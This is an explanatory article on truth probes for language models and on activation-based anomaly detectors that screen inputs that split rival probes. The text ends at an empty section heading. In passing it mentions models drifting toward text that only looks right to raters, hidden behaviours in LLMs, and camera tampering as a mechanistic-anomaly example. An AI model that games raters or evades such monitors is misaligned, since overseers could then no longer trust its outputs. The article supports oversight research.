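# Screening inputs that split truth probes with activation anomaly detection

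## Truth probes, rival candidates and the inputs that split them

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and scores whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers want such probes because a model's written answers don't reliably reflect the information inside it. A model trained to imitate human writing can repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings can drift towards text that merely looks right to the raters.

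Several truth probes can fit the same data equally well but give opposite answers on other text. One way to choose among them is to find texts on which they disagree and use a small number of trusted labels there. This search may also return texts that split the probes only because they push the model into internal states that ordinary writing never produces. One proposal is to remove such texts with activation anomaly detection, which measures how unusual an internal state is. No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure, so the evidence for and against it has to come from tests of its parts. The underlying idea goes back to work from 2022 and 2023.

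### Reading truth from an activation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. They gave it sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and read the activation at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence.

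The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The sigmoid function then turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A positive sum gives a score above 0.5, which counts as "true". Training adjusts the weights so that true statements get positive sums and false ones get negative sums. Geometrically, the weights are a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

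An invented model has activations with only two numbers, x and y. True statements land close to x = 2, false ones land close to x = −2, and y always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Probe A outputs x, and probe B outputs x + y. For a true statement, A's output is about 2 and B's is between about 1.5 and 2.5. For a false one, both outputs are negative. The probes therefore classify every statement the same way, and collecting more statements of the same sort will not help anyone choose between them. A and B are both candidate probes, meaning that each fits the available data and might be the one that tracks what the model represents as true.

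Real models leave plenty of room for rival truth probes. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that, in small language models, a single direction captures only part of the truth signal, and less of it where the model has learned fewer of the facts. Probes can also disagree on ordinary text. For example, Poulis and colleagues found that early-layer probes reversed their classifications on sentences containing "not".

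### Contrast-consistent search

Training a probe normally requires labelled statements, but people cannot label statements whose truth they are unable to judge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to address this problem. CCS turns a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Exactly one of them is true, and CCS uses that fact to train a probe without anyone having to know which one it is.

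The model processes both texts, and the researchers record an activation for each. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" group, because otherwise the easiest difference for a probe to pick up would be the last word. The probe then scores both texts. Call the scores Y and N. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, averaged over all the questions:

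(Y − (1 − N))² + min(Y, N)²

The left-hand term is the consistency loss. It is zero when the two scores add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could make this term zero by scoring everything 0.5, so the right-hand term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller of the two scores towards zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01. Two scores of 0.5 give 0.25, and two scores of 0.9, which treat both "Yes" and "No" as true, give 1.45. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the method needs no labels.

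The CCS loss is also the same for a probe that gets every answer right and one that gets every answer backwards, since scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. With that choice, CCS averaged 71.2% across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. They also put a series of wrong answers before the question to test whether the models would continue to answer wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but for UnifiedQA the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS held up.

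### How many truth-like features are there?

A probe can be accurate on questions that people can already answer without having found the model's own belief. ("Belief" is shorthand here; Burns doubted that the models of the time had beliefs in any deep sense.) A feature for what a person would say would help a model predict human writing, so the model may well have one. That feature would follow the same rule of negation and give the same answers on easy questions.

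In December 2022, Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, guessed that a model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. It might help a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think it true, but it would hardly help to represent whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the text had mentioned him. If there are only a few such features, researchers can list them, for instance by finding one with CCS and then searching for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first. One of them should be the model's own belief, and identifying it would then take only a few bits of information, where each bit is the answer to a well-posed yes-or-no question. Burns usually imagined one to three bits, and thought that needing ten, enough to distinguish 1,024 candidates, would not make much difference.

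Burns's main example has two candidate features, "what a human would say" and "what the model believes". They differ on questions that only a stronger-than-human model can judge. On these, the human feature should be near 50/50, since people don't know the answer, while the belief feature should strongly favor one answer. That difference would identify the belief feature without any labels. One reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, in which case both features would strongly favor an answer. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. His reply works for this pair of candidates, but is less helpful when both features represent the views of somebody with firm opinions.

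*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss has no special connection with knowledge. A probe can achieve a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Suppose the probe's scores are Y = h and N = 1 − h, where h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. The consistency loss is zero because 1 − N equals h, and the confidence loss is zero because one of the two scores is always 0.

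The theorem shows only that such a probe exists. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may not be linear and that training may never find it. Their experiments partly address these concerns. When they ended each film-review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the label-free methods dropped to chance at telling good reviews from bad, and many of the CCS runs sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When they instead inserted the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. The methods had learned whichever feature was most prominent in the activations.

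More recent results are similar. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added a character who agrees with one of two solutions to a maths problem, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. They also combined many label-free probes, hoping that at least one would be right, an approach similar to Burns's enumeration. This helped in some cases, but not reliably. This kind of search can also only find concepts that are prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a deliberately hopeless test in which a newer label-free method did no better than guessing at a hidden preference for poems that mention the sun.

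Farquhar and colleagues doubt the guess that models have few truth-like features. Internet text comes from rival political groups, many cultures and believers in various superstitions, and a model predicts it better if it can represent what each of them holds true. As a toy case, suppose a model reserves one number in its activation for each of d facts, and sets it to +1 when a text asserts the fact and −1 when a text denies it. Any probe whose weights are all +1 or −1 then respects negation perfectly, and there are 2^d such probes. Real models are unlikely to be this tidy, but they may well store bundles of facts, such as the claims that one party accepts and another rejects, and these bundles could combine in the same way.

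In 2023, Fabien Roger ran CCS twenty times on the same model, each time forcing the new probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests at least twenty candidates. Burns responded that if true and false statements form two well-separated clouds of points, many different planes will pass between them, and all those probes would sort statements in practically the same way. Roger's experiment does not decide between the two readings, and the difference matters. Twenty probes that give the same answers on all ordinary text are like A and B above, and it takes an unusual input to make them disagree.

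### What a label is worth

Labels for hard questions take a lot of time or effort to get, because someone has to run an experiment, wait for an event or check a long argument. It therefore matters which questions get labeled.

Suppose there are eight candidates. If all eight call a statement true, a "true" label eliminates none of them, and a "false" label shows only that all eight are wrong about that statement. If four say "true" and four say "false", either label eliminates four. Two more even splits leave one candidate, so three labels are enough. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives the general rule that identifying one of N hypotheses takes at least log₂ N queries (here, log₂ 8 = 3). It also gives a condition under which always choosing the most even split stays within a constant factor of that minimum. This is why Burns could be relaxed about 1,024 candidates, which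 need ten labels under ideal conditions. The toy case with 2 to the power d candidates would need d labels, which are easy to get from thousands of facts.

Three labels are enough only if each text splits the remaining candidates evenly. If each available text separates just one candidate from the other seven, the worst case is seven labels. The basic procedure described in *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) also assumes that the labels are correct and that the right hypothesis is among the candidates. If no candidate tracks the model's belief, the procedure will still leave one candidate after three labels.

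Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, applied the principle to image and text classifiers. Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that learns the animal and one that learns the background will both label every photograph correctly, but a single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert can distinguish them. The method trains several such classifiers, ranks unlabelled items by how much the classifiers' outputs differ, and requests labels for the highest-ranked items. In tests where a misleading feature matched the label throughout the training data, the method used four labels and beat two other methods that used 128.

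Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues provides a similar case in language models. A character called Alice sorts texts by topic correctly, except that she always answers wrongly when the text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers on company texts, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. The probes performed well on the other topics. A probe that reproduces Alice's errors and one that doesn't will therefore give opposite answers on any company text. Such a text is a splitting input for that pair, and labelling it rules out one of the two probes.

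### Splits with and without a meaning

Lee and colleagues chose inputs from data they already had. An input chosen this way may be unusual, such as a photograph of a cow in the desert, but it is still a real photograph of a cow. If truth probes agree on all the available text, researchers would have to find new inputs, perhaps by having an optimiser alter a text until the probes disagree.

Suppose the optimiser finds a true sentence with a string of odd characters attached, and its activation lands at x = 2, y = −9. Probe A's sum is 2, so A outputs "true". Probe B's sum is −7, so B outputs "false". The label is "true", so the researchers reject B. But no ordinary text produces such a y value, and B's output there has no bearing on which probe tracks the model's belief. The researchers have used a label and may have rejected the right probe. An input like this is an off-manifold artifact.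 It splits the probes only because its activation lies where ordinary text never goes, and the split doesn't reflect a difference in meaning.

Suppose instead that y measures the gap between human opinion and the model's own belief. It stayed near zero in the earlier data because people and the model agreed on every statement. A question that people get wrong moves the activation to x = 2, y = −3. A outputs "true" and B, with a sum of −1, outputs "false", because B has been tracking human opinion all along. This input is a meaningful novel case, since it is unlike the earlier data and the probes disagree on it because they track different things. Such inputs are the best ones to label.

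An anomaly screen is meant to keep inputs of this sort and drop the artifacts. It uses a reference set of ordinary or trusted texts, whose activations define what is normal. Each new activation gets an anomaly score for how much it differs from the reference set, and the screen flags any score above a threshold. In the toy model, a screen that flags any y more than 5 away from zero removes the artifact and keeps the meaningful case. One that flags any y more than 1 away removes both, and flagging the meaningful case is a false alarm. The toy model places the artifact further from zero than the meaningful case, which makes screening easier, but that order may not hold in an actual model. The questions in Burns's example, which only a stronger-than-human model can judge, may get anomaly scores as high as a string of odd characters.

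## How the detectors score an internal state

A hard but meaningful question can score as high as a string of odd characters, depending on what the screen compares it with and how it measures the difference. To build a screen, researchers choose a reference set, then pick the layer and token at which to read activations. They fit a detector to the reference activations and use it to score each new activation. If they read several layers, they combine the scores. Finally, they set the threshold.

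### Choosing what counts as normal

For truth probes, the reference set could be the statements on which the candidate probes agree, such as short sentences about cities. A detector fitted only to these would probably treat a poem or a line of code as abnormal, although language models often process both. Fitting the detector to a broad sample of web text avoids this problem, but then it might count almost anything as normal. As *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes, the line between familiar and unfamiliar input has become blurry for models trained on very large and varied web corpora.

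Researchers have used both broad and narrow reference sets. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) fitted its detector to 1,000 random sentences from the British National Corpus, which covers many genres. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used easy questions as its reference set and scored much harder questions against it. A screen for splitting inputs would also have to go from easy questions to harder ones, since trusted answers are available mainly for easy questions.

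The choice of layer also affects which inputs look abnormal. Li and colleagues tested three 12-layer language models by checking whether an ungrammatical sentence scored higher than its correct version. The best layer was the ninth for BERT, the eleventh for RoBERTa and the sixth for XLNet, and accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer in all three. In the lower layers, the score correlated strongly with word frequency, because rare words produced activations at the edge of the reference cloud. A screen that uses an early layer may therefore flag a technical term because it is rare.

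The simple default for truth probes is to score the same activation that the probes read. If the probes read the final full stop at layer 15, an odd activation elsewhere in the text matters only if it changes that one. Some detectors instead average the activations of all the tokens, as in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026). Averaging covers the whole text but dilutes local oddities. If five tokens in a text of 100 have strange activations, the average shifts only a twentieth as far as those five activations do.

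### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the reference mean, in units of the reference set's own spread in each direction. Fitting the detector means computing the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, a table that records how much each number in the activation varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. The squared distance of a new activation a is

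d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

If the numbers are uncorrelated, this score is the sum, over all axes, of the squared difference from the mean divided by the variance on that axis.

If a reference set has mean zero and two uncorrelated axes, with a variance of 4 on the first and 0.25 on the second, the point (4, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16/4 = 4, so its distance is 2. The point (0, 2) has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16, so its distance is 4. The points' ordinary distances from zero are 4 and 2. Ordinary distance therefore ranks (4, 0) as more anomalous, while Mahalanobis distance ranks (0, 2) as more anomalous because the reference set hardly varies along the second axis.

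Li and colleagues showed that if one fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the reference activations, the negative log of its density equals d²/2 plus a constant. Ranking texts by distance is therefore the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under that Gaussian.

The main practical difficulty is getting enough reference texts. A set of n activations can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. With one activation of 4,096 numbers from each of 1,000 texts, at least 3,097 directions have no variance, and the formula would divide by zero. Li and colleagues avoided this by using the activation at every token. Their 1,000 sentences had about 15 tokens each, which gave roughly 15,000 activations of 768 numbers. A screen that uses only the activation at the final full stop has one per text, so it needs many more texts or a correction to the covariance matrix.

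One repair is to add a small constant λ to every variance, as Barkley and colleagues did. This adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, makes the formula computable but also changes what the distance measures. With λ = 1, the variances in the example become 5 and 1.25, and both points get a distance of about 1.79. With a larger λ, (4, 0) becomes the stranger point, as it was under the check on length. If λ is large enough, the differences in variance between directions have little effect, and the Mahalanobis distance becomes nearly proportional to ordinary distance from the mean.

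Another repair is to drop the directions in which the reference set doesn't vary. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) did this for one of their detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They also tried using only the top principal components, which are the directions in which the reference activations vary most. In the example, keeping only the top component leaves (4, 0) with a distance of 2 and gives (0, 2) a distance of zero. Dropping directions is a serious drawback in a screen against off-manifold artifacts, because an artifact may well move activations along directions in which ordinary text never moves them.

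### Subtracting a background distance

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) introduced a variant for reference sets that fall into groups. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the reference data.) It addressed the finding that the ordinary distance often misses inputs whose meaning is close to the reference set. As *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) writes it, the relative distance for group k is

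RMD_k = MD_k − MD_0

where MD_k is the squared distance to the center of group k, and MD_0 is the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to the whole reference set. The anomaly score is the smallest RMD_k over all the groups. The subtraction removes whatever is equally unusual for the group and for the set as a whole.

For truth probes, subtracting the background distance can cancel the signal the screen is meant to find. Take the earlier toy model, with true statements around x = 2 and false ones around x = −2, each group with a variance of 0.25 on both axes. Over the whole set, the variance is 4.25 along x and 0.25 along y. An ordinary true statement at (2, 0) has a group distance of 0 and a background distance of 0.94, so it scores −0.94. The artifact at (2, −9) has a group distance of 324 and a background distance of 324.94, so it also scores −0.94. The variant would flag a point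 halfway between "true" and "false", but it gives the artifact the same score as an ordinary statement. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified relative distance in preliminary tests and dropped it because the plain distance worked better.

### Checking the norm

The norm of an activation is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A norm check flags activations whose norm is much larger or smaller than usual. It needs no covariance matrix and works with a small reference set. It also has some basis in theory. If the 4,096 numbers in an activation were independent, with mean zero and variance 1, nearly every activation would have a norm close to 64, the square root of 4,096.

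In many language models, a few of the numbers in an activation are far larger than the rest. If one number is 500 and the other 4,095 are around 1, the norm is about 504. Doubling all the others raises the norm only to about 516, which makes the change hard to detect from the norm. Dividing each number by its usual spread before computing the norm reduces this problem. The Mahalanobis distance does this automatically, provided that the reference set includes the same large values.

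These very large values often occur at the first token. In models that process text from left to right, this token is usually a fixed marker for the start of the text. Its activation is the same whatever follows, so it contains no information about the input, but it can dominate an average over tokens. A marker with a norm of 1,000 adds 100 to the average of a ten-token text but only 10 to that of a 100-token text, so the norm ends up measuring length. Leaving the marker out of the average prevents this.

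Length affects other scores as well. Li and colleagues added up the scores of all the tokens in a sentence. This works for pairs of sentences of similar length, but it would make long texts look abnormal in a collection of mixed lengths. Averaging causes problems with short texts instead, because an average over a few tokens varies more. When Barkley and colleagues scored prompts token by token, the scores were unstable at first and became more reliable as the text grew. A screen with a reference set of long texts may flag short ones because of this variation alone.

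The norm can also distort the Mahalanobis distance. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein found that activation norms in image classifiers varied far more than they would under a Gaussian distribution. Images with large norms got high anomaly scores whether or not they were unusual, while images of a single color, which have small norms, often passed as normal. Müller and Hein therefore divided each activation by its own norm before fitting and scoring, which improved detection consistently across 44 image models. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) makes this scaling adjustable, so researchers can remove only part of the variation in norm.

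Dividing an activation by its norm discards its length, so (4, 0) and (40, 0) both become (1, 0). The normalised distance would therefore miss an artifact that only stretches an activation. A screen could catch such cases by also checking the norm. The evidence for normalising comes from image models, so the method would need testing on the activations that truth probes read.

### Detectors based on local density

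Reference activations may form several clusters with different spreads, which a single Gaussian describes poorly. The local outlier factor instead estimates the density of reference activations around a new point's nearest neighbors and divides it by the density around the point itself. In a tight cluster whose members are about 1 apart, a new point 5 away from its neighbors scores around 5. In a loose cluster with gaps of about 10, a point 10 away scores around 1, which is normal. The method has to store the whole reference set, and the result depends on how many neighbors it uses.

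A Gaussian mixture adds up the densities of several Gaussians, each with its own center, spread and share of the data. A text on any well-represented topic can then count as normal even if it is far from the overall mean. However, each Gaussian needs enough data to estimate its own covariance matrix. Li and colleagues tried mixtures as a variation on their detector and found no significant improvement over a single Gaussian. EleutherAI also used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the reference activations at random places. Points that end up alone after only a few splits count as anomalies.

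Normalising flows can describe more complicated shapes. A flow is a neural network that converts activations into a simple distribution by steps that can all run backwards. If g is the conversion, the density of an activation follows from

log p(a) = log q(g(a)) + log |det ∂g/∂a|

where q is the simple distribution and the last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes space near a. Johnston and colleagues trained a flow whose outputs followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They tried the density itself as a score and also measured the Mahalanobis distance of the flow's outputs.

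A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few features out of a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, which makes this description of the activation more readable. Johnston and colleagues counted the features that were active on a new text but had never been active in the reference set. If a text activates 40 features, three of which were never active in the reference set, its score is 3. They also computed a Mahalanobis distance on the features, ignoring correlations between them, which requires only one variance per feature.

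*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) scores an activation by combining the total number of active SAE features with the reconstruction error, the gap between the activation and the SAE's version of it. The reasoning is that an activation far from ordinary ones will need many features, or will be reconstructed poorly even with many. The two parts of this score could be more useful separately for splitting inputs. A statement about medicine may activate features that a reference set about cities never did, but an SAE trained on broad text should still reconstruct its activation well. A string of odd characters might leave a large error. A count of unseen features would flag both texts, while the error might flag only the string. However, the SAE work described here didn't test splitting inputs.

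### Generative models of activations

Since 2026, researchers have also trained large generative models on activations, in much the same way as others train image generators on photographs. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, used one billion activations from web text, leaving out the start-of-text marker. They mixed each activation z with random noise ε to get

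z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). A network then learned to predict ε − z from the mixture and t. Running the process in reverse turns pure noise into a new activation, one small step at a time.

The same model can repair an activation that has moved outside the usual region. Luo and colleagues altered a language model's activations to steer its writing, mixed them with an equal part of noise, and then removed the noise in 20 steps. This moved the activations back towards ordinary ones and made the language model's text more fluent at the same steering strength. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models of protein sequences.

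Luo and colleagues used their model for steering and probing, but it could also serve as a screen. The distance between an activation and its repaired version would be a natural anomaly score. Researchers could also check whether two truth probes still disagree after the repair. If the disagreement disappears, it may have been an artifact, but the repair might also have erased an unusual but meaningful state. The model also represents normal activations imperfectly. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations, was 5.93 between generated and real activations, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations.

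Barkley and colleagues did build a detector from a generative model of this kind. It is much smaller, with about eight million parameters, and it measures typicality, which differs from density. In a Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, the density is highest at the center, yet practically no samples lie there. Almost all of them lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 64. The detector uses the ratio

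T = ‖s‖² / κ

where s is the slope of the log density at a point and κ measures how sharply the log density curves there. For a standard Gaussian, T equals the squared norm divided by the number of dimensions. It is 0 at the center, about 1 on the shell and 4 at twice the shell's radius. The detector learns which values of T are common in the reference set and flags texts whose values are rare, whether they are too low or too high. It added 5.4 milliseconds per text on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, although in their tests the plain Mahalanobis distance did about as well on that model.

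### Scoring the reasons for an answer

All of these scores measure how unusual an activation is, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection concerns how the model arrived at its output. Paul Christiano set out the idea for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in November 2022. His example is a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. If a thief tampered with the cameras to keep the picture the same, the model would predict that picture for a different reason.

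In general, f is a number computed from the model's output that varies around an average on the trusted data. For a new input x*, the task is to find how much of the gap between f(x*) and this average comes from the reasons that normally make f vary. Christiano stressed that this differs from looking for strange inputs, since a model can process an odd text normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. For a splitting input, f could be the difference between the two probes' scores.

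Christiano also sketched a rule for cases with several reasons. Researchers assume that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the effect in the trusted data. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect might then be the full set of good ones, so a new input passes only if every such set explains it. Suppose three reasons account for 90%, 8% and 2% of the effect, and ε is 5%. An input that depends on the 2% reason fails, because the other two cover 98% without it. An input that depends on the 8% reason passes, because no set reaches 95% without that reason. If ε is 10%, that input fails too.

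The rule can therefore reject an input whose reason is legitimate but rare. Christiano saw a more serious problem with reasons that are entirely new. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted data, the method may treat a clever defense against a thief as just as suspicious as tampering with the cameras. Other meaningful novel cases could set off false alarms in the same way, even when the method examines reasons instead of activations.

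ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of a "reason", so later experiments used substitutes. The simplest is to score activations with the detectors above. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce the first model's activations on ordinary prompts. A new prompt's anomaly score is the gap between the two models' activations, measured as ordinary distance or as a difference in direction. The gap should be small when the first model works as usual and large when it runs a hidden behavior that the ordinary prompts never triggered.

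### Attribution patching

Johnston and colleagues also estimated which attention heads drove a model's answer. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. The direct way to test a head is to replace its output with its average output, run the model again and see how the answer changes. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this would take 1,024 extra runs for every text.

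Attribution patching estimates all these changes from a single run and a backward pass through the model. The backward pass computes gradients, which say how quickly the answer would change if each internal number changed slightly. If o is a head's output, o′ is the replacement and S is the score for the answer, then

change in S ≈ (o′ − o)ᵀ ∂S/∂o

Johnston and colleagues took S to be the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". Suppose a head outputs (3, 1), its average output is (1, 1), and the gradient of S with respect to its output is (0.5, −2). Replacing the output with the average would change S by an estimated (1 − 3) × 0.5 + 0 × (−2) = −1, so the head's departure from its average added about 1 to the preference for "Yes". Doing this for every head gives 32 numbers per layer, which can be scored like an activation, using a Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor. A high score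 means that an unusual combination of heads produced the answer. The estimate assumes that S changes linearly with the head's output, so it can be wrong when the average is very different from the actual output.

Another version, called probe shift, estimates how changes inside the model affect a probe that predicts the model's answers. Truth probes would need a similar version, with S as the gap between two candidate probes' scores. The list would then show which heads caused the split. Two texts with the same gap could have very different lists, and a detector that reads only the probes' layer might miss that difference.

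### Scoring one text or a whole batch

EleutherAI and Johnston et al. distinguish two settings. In the online setting, the detector uses only the reference set and judges each new text as it arrives. In the offline setting, it can also use the whole batch of new texts, without knowing which are anomalous. A search for splitting inputs can return hundreds of texts at once, so the offline setting would often be available.

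A simple offline detector fits one Gaussian to the reference activations and another to the new batch. A text scores high if its activations are much more probable under the batch's Gaussian than under the reference Gaussian. Johnston and colleagues also extended this to a mixture. They started from the same two Gaussians, estimated how strongly each new text belonged to each one, refitted both, and repeated these steps until the fit converged.

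The quantum entropy score gives extra weight to directions in which the batch varies more than the reference set does. It first rescales the axes so that the reference set has a variance of 1 in every direction. In the two-point example, (4, 0) becomes (2, 0) and (0, 2) becomes (0, 4), and the plain distance from the center now equals the Mahalanobis distance. If the new batch has a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, something in the batch is pushing activations along the first axis. Measured only in that direction, the points score 2 and 0, so their order reverses again. A setting controls where the quantum entropy score falls between the Mahalanobis distance and this single-direction score.

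Offline detectors did somewhat better in both groups' experiments. The advantage should be greatest when many anomalies have the same cause, as they might if an optimiser produces them by the same trick. But a shared cause need not be an artifact. If half the batch is about medicine and the reference set isn't, the detector will flag the medical inputs too.

### Perplexity as a baseline

Perplexity does not use activations at all. It measures how unexpected a text is, using the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it:

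perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i)

If a model assigns three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Random characters usually have very high perplexity, so a perplexity check alone may catch crude artifacts. An activation-based screen is worth the extra work only if it catches artifacts that perplexity misses or raises fewer false alarms.

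As Li and colleagues point out, a text's probability is a single number and can't show what kind of oddity caused it, whereas scores from different layers may help to tell the kinds apart. An optimiser could also find a fluent text that puts the model in a strange state. Perplexity would miss this text, but the activation it produces might still be unusual. A correct statement full of rare technical terms, meanwhile, may have high perplexity and be flagged needlessly.

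### Combining layers and setting the threshold

A screen that uses several layers needs one final score. EleutherAI tried scoring each layer and combining the scores, and also tried joining the measurements from all layers into one list before scoring. Joining the activations of 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each gives a list of 131,072 numbers, which makes the shortage of reference texts much worse. Joining is therefore better suited to the shorter lists from attribution patching.

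Averaging separate scores is easier, but the layers' scores must be on the same scale. If normal scores run from 95 to 105 at one layer and from 0.9 to 1.1 at another, a highly abnormal score of 5 at the second layer raises the average by only about 2, which is about as much as ordinary variation at the first layer moves it. Dividing each layer's scores by their spread in the reference set fixes this. Taking the highest score instead of the average would catch an anomaly that appears in only one layer, but it gives ordinary texts more chances to be flagged. With 32 independent layers and a 1% false-alarm rate at each, about 28% of ordinary texts would be flagged at one or more layers. Real layers are not independent, so the figure would be lower.

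Researchers usually place the threshold at a percentile of the scores on normal data. Müller and Hein let 95% of normal images pass, and Barkley and colleagues marked the 99th percentile. Rules of thumb such as "three standard deviations" don't work because the average squared Mahalanobis distance in a Gaussian equals the number of dimensions, so a distance of 64 is typical in 4,096 dimensions.

The threshold should also be set using ordinary texts that were not used to fit the detector. With 1,000 reference texts in 4,096 dimensions, a detector that uses only the directions in which those texts vary will normally give every one of them a squared distance of exactly 999. Because these scores are the same however much the texts differ, they can't be used to estimate how a new text will score.

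A threshold at the 99th percentile gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% only for texts like those in the reference set. Conformal methods can turn the percentile into a formal guarantee, but only for such texts. Meaningful novel cases are by definition unlike the reference set, so researchers would have to measure separately how many of them the screen flags.

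## What distance and density can show in principle

If two probes agree closely on ordinary text, they can disagree sharply only on an unusual activation. Researchers can therefore predict, before running any experiment, that every input that splits the probes will produce an activation some distance from the reference set, whatever the text means.

### The distance behind every split

The following calculation doesn't come from a published paper. The "gap" is the difference between the two probes' sums before the sigmoid. If the probes' weights are w_A and w_B, the gap for an activation a is vᵀa plus a constant, where v = w_A − w_B. Its variance across the reference set is vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in that set.

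Suppose a new activation moves the gap by t from its reference mean, so that t = vᵀ(a − μ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about products of vectors, then sets a minimum for the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² ≥ t² / (vᵀΣv)

The right-hand side is the square of the number of standard deviations between the gap and its mean. If the gap is six standard deviations from its mean, the activation's Mahalanobis distance is at least six. This holds for any reference set, Gaussian or not.

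In the toy model, A outputs x and B outputs x + y, so the gap depends only on y, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. The question that people get wrong has y = −3, which moves the gap by six standard deviations, so its squared distance is at least 36. The string of odd characters has y = −9, which moves the gap by 18 standard deviations, so its squared distance is at least 324. The more closely the probes agree on ordinary text, the smaller the gap's variance vᵀΣv is, and the more unusual a split of a given size has to be. This is awkward because close agreement on ordinary text is the reason researchers would search for splitting inputs.

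Whether a screen detects the extra distance depends on what else it measures. The gap between A's and B's sums averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a new text, A's sum is +2 and B's is −2, so the gap of 4 is eight standard deviations from the mean and adds 64 to the squared distance. If the reference activations are Gaussian, which real ones are at best approximately, and each has 4,096 numbers, their squared distances average 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90.5 (the square root of twice the number of dimensions). The split therefore raises the score by only about 0.7 standard deviations.

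The AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.0. Here the AUROC is about 0.69, and a threshold at the 99th percentile of normal cases would flag only about 5% of such splits, because the split adds little to the squared distance compared with ordinary variation in thousands of other directions. If the probes normally agreed twice as closely, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same split would add 256 to the squared distance and the AUROC would rise to about 0.98.

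A detector that measures only along the direction v doesn't have the dilution problem. Under the Gaussian assumption, ordinary text would reach eight standard deviations about once in 800 trillion cases, so this detector would flag every split that large. But it measures the same gap between the probes in different units, so a flag would only show that the probes disagree, which researchers already know.

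Neither detector separates artifacts from meaningful cases. Researchers could try subtracting t²/(vᵀΣv) from d² and screening on the remainder, so that no text scores high merely for splitting the probes. In the toy model, the remainder is 0.94 for both the artifact and the meaningful question, because they differ only in y. In a real model, an artifact might also be odd in other directions, and then the remainder would help, but a question from an unfamiliar field could be odd in other directions too.

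### High density in the wrong places

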